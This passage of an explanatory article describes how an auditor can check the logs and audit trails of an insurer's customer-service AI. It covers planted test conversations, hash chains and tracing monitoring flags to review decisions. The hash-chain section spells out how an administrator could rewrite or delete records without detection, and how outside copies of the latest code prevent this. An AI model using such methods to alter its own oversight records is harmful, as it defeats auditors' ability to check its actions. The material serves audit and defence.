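Some gaps have ordinary explanations. The application may resend a request after a timeout and log it only once, or a programmer may run tests with the live system's key. The auditor should ask for evidence of these explanations, since someone could blame retries for a gap of any size.

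An insurer that hosts its own model receives no bill for its calls, so the auditor could instead use a counter on the model's servers or network equipment, preferably one that a different team controls. If the counter and the log depend on the same software, one fault could remove a call from both.

### Planting conversations

Next, the auditor holds her own conversations with the system and looks for them in the log. She uses the public chat window so that her messages take the same route as a customer's, and she uses ordinary-looking accounts that the logging team can't recognise. Before she starts, she gives a list of the planned conversations to someone outside that team. This prevents the team from choosing afterwards which ones count.

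Because she knows what happened, she can check whether the records are accurate as well as whether they exist. If she received a refund of £37.42 at 16:20 and the log shows the same refund at 17:20, the log probably has a time-zone error. If the log contains a sentence that never appeared on her screen, it may be storing the model's draft instead of the final reply.

Planting isn't a very good way to find small random gaps. If the log loses 0.5% of conversations at random, the chance that 60 planted conversations all appear is

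0.995⁶⁰ ≈ 74%.

The auditor would need to plant about 600 conversations for a 95% chance of finding at least one missing from the log. But if the log loses half of all refund conversations, planting ten of them would almost certainly reveal the problem, since the chance that all ten appear is about 0.1%. She should divide her conversations among the tools, languages and types of device instead of copying the usual mix of traffic. She should also vary the wording, in case the log has a gap like the one in Microsoft's Copilot.

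### Rebuilding a past answer

The auditor then picks an old reply and asks the insurer to reconstruct how it was produced, using only the insurer's records. A reply from a four-month-old complaint is a good choice if the customer kept a screenshot, because the auditor can compare the records with something the insurer doesn't control. Staff should be able to produce the model version, system prompt, documents, settings and conversation history, and the name of whoever approved the prompt. The insurer passes if it recovers the full input and the original reply, even if rerunning the input produces different wording.

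Ojewale and colleagues wanted to solve this problem for their hypothetical bank after the complaint about its mortgage assistant. They propose an *audit trail* that records technical changes and human decisions together in chronological order. The bank's investigators could select one deployment and a range of dates, then see when the assistant reached that group of customers, which prompt was live and who had approved it. They could also see any exception to the normal rules, with its reason and conditions.

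A shared record allows some automatic checks. For example, software could search for any version that went live before somebody approved it. If the approvals were in emails and the release dates in a separate system, an auditor might have to compare them by hand.

Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that the trail can show the order of events without showing that one caused another. The bank would still have to analyse the conversation and interview staff to learn why the advice was wrong.

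Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source program to demonstrate the idea. It can record training runs, datasets, live requests and approvals, and check the resulting file for changes. But they did not test it in a working company, and both the bank example and a second one about medical notes are invented. The program is good evidence that such a record can be built, but it doesn't show whether investigators would solve cases faster or whether managers would fill in the approvals honestly. They suggest field experiments to find out whether the possibility of an audit changes people's behaviour.

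The insurer would also have to make the program save full replies before using it to settle disputes. For live requests, the program stores codes calculated from the request and response, with an optional short preview. A code can confirm that a saved copy is unchanged, but nobody can recover a lost reply from it.

### Who read or changed the records

The auditor also needs to know who could have interfered with the records. She asks for a list of every person and program that can read, edit or delete them, and compares it with the current staff list. The access list may include a contractor who has left or an analytics tool that nobody uses any more.

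She then tests the controls. An employee opens one of her planted conversations at an agreed time, and she checks that the access log contains his name and that time. She also asks an engineer with ordinary access to change a refund from £450 to £150 in a test copy. If the change succeeds, the system should at least have recorded who made it.

Administrators are harder to check because they may be able to edit both a record and the log of edits. A *hash chain* can make such changes detectable. The software calculates a code, or hash, for each record from that record's text and the previous record's hash.

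The example below has three refunds. The codes are invented and shortened to four characters. Ojewale and colleagues use SHA-256, which produces codes usually written with 64 characters.

| Record | Event | Previous code | Own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02, refund of £180 | GENESIS | 7c1e |
| 2 | 14:05, refund of £450 | 7c1e | b904 |
| 3 | 14:09, refund of £60 | b904 | 2fa8 |

1. The software combines the first record with a fixed starting word, here "GENESIS", and calculates the code 7c1e.
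2. It puts 7c1e into the second record and calculates a code from the whole record, including 7c1e. The result is b904.
3. It puts b904 into the third record and calculates 2fa8.

The auditor's software checks the chain by recalculating each record's code. If an administrator has changed £450 to £150 in the second record, the calculation gives 51d3 instead of the stored b904, and the software reports a mismatch. If the administrator also replaces the stored b904 with 51d3, the mismatch moves to the third record, which still contains b904 as the second record's code.

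But he can correct that too. If he puts 51d3 into the third record and recalculates its code as e66c, the chain is consistent again. A program could do this for a million records very quickly. Unless somebody he can't influence kept a copy of the original final code, 2fa8, the auditor can't detect the change. The insurer could send the latest code to its auditor every hour, which would limit undetected rewriting to the records made since the last copy.

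Deleting the most recent records is even easier. If the administrator deletes the record of the third refund, the first two records still form a valid chain. Ojewale and colleagues write that repeating the calculations can confirm that nobody has altered or shortened the log, but that claim is too strong for a chain without outside evidence. Tallam is more careful, saying that detecting a removal requires a later record or a regular statement of the latest code. Ojewale and colleagues also suggest digital signatures and outside timestamping as stronger options, though a signature helps only if the administrator can't use the signing key.

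Even a perfectly protected chain can't prove that the software recorded every event or that the records are true. If the refund tool paid £450 but never wrote a record, the £180 and £60 refunds would still form a valid chain. If a bug recorded the £450 as £45, the chain would protect the wrong amount. The auditor needs bank statements to find either error.

Hash chains also complicate lawful deletion. If the insurer puts customers' messages directly into the chain, deleting an old message breaks it. The insurer could instead store the messages separately and put only their codes in the chain. It could then delete a message and still check the order of the remaining records. For short messages, it should mix a random value into each code and delete that value with the message, so that nobody can find the text by guessing. For deleting whole records, Tallam offers a choice between keeping enough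 cryptographic proof to check the rest and accepting a date before which nobody can verify the chain.

### Following flags to decisions

Finally, the auditor checks whether anyone acted on what the monitoring found. The insurer's check for false promises produces about 7,650 flags in 30 days. The auditor picks 60 at random and traces each one to the reviewer who read it, the time, the verdict and any action taken. Even if she can trace all 60, about 5% of all the flags, or roughly 380 a month, could still have no traceable review.

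A flag with no decision attached may mean that nobody read it, or that a reviewer cleared it and the software lost the verdict. Tallam argues that records used in an audit must distinguish a missing record from an event that never happened. The insurer could do this by creating a numbered decision record, marked "waiting", as soon as each flag appears. A flag that nobody has read would still be marked "waiting" weeks later, whereas a lost verdict would leave a gap in the numbers.

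This is part of a broader distinction Tallam makes between debugging logs and audit evidence. Programmers write debugging logs to fix faults, and decide which events to include and how to describe them. For a refund, such a log might contain only "refund ok, 0.9 seconds". This is enough for an engineer looking for a slow server, but an auditor needs to know who requested the refund, whose authority the assistant used, which rule allowed it, what the system decided and whether the payment went through. Tallam's design therefore uses the same fields for every decision, protects each record with a signature and a chain, and includes references to related records.

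These references help auditors detect missing records. If a payment record contains the number of a permission check, but there is no record of that check, the auditor knows that a record is missing.

Tallam tested this part of the design on 1,000 synthetic workflows by removing some records and reconstructing what the system might have done. The possibilities always included everything it had done. But Tallam defines a good reconstruction as one that narrows as more records become available, and reports that the tested one never narrowed, so it isn't clear how well that part worked. The test also doesn't show whether a real company would produce complete records. Tallam calls the records "complete by construction", but this can be true only of actions that go through the system. If an engineer's script sends £450 directly through the payment service, the system will produce no evidence of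 it.

The auditor should therefore also work backwards from actions. She could take 20 accounts the insurer has restricted and ask for the flag, the evidence and the reviewer's decision behind each restriction. If three customers lost access to refunds and nobody can produce a reason, the insurer should restore their access while it investigates.
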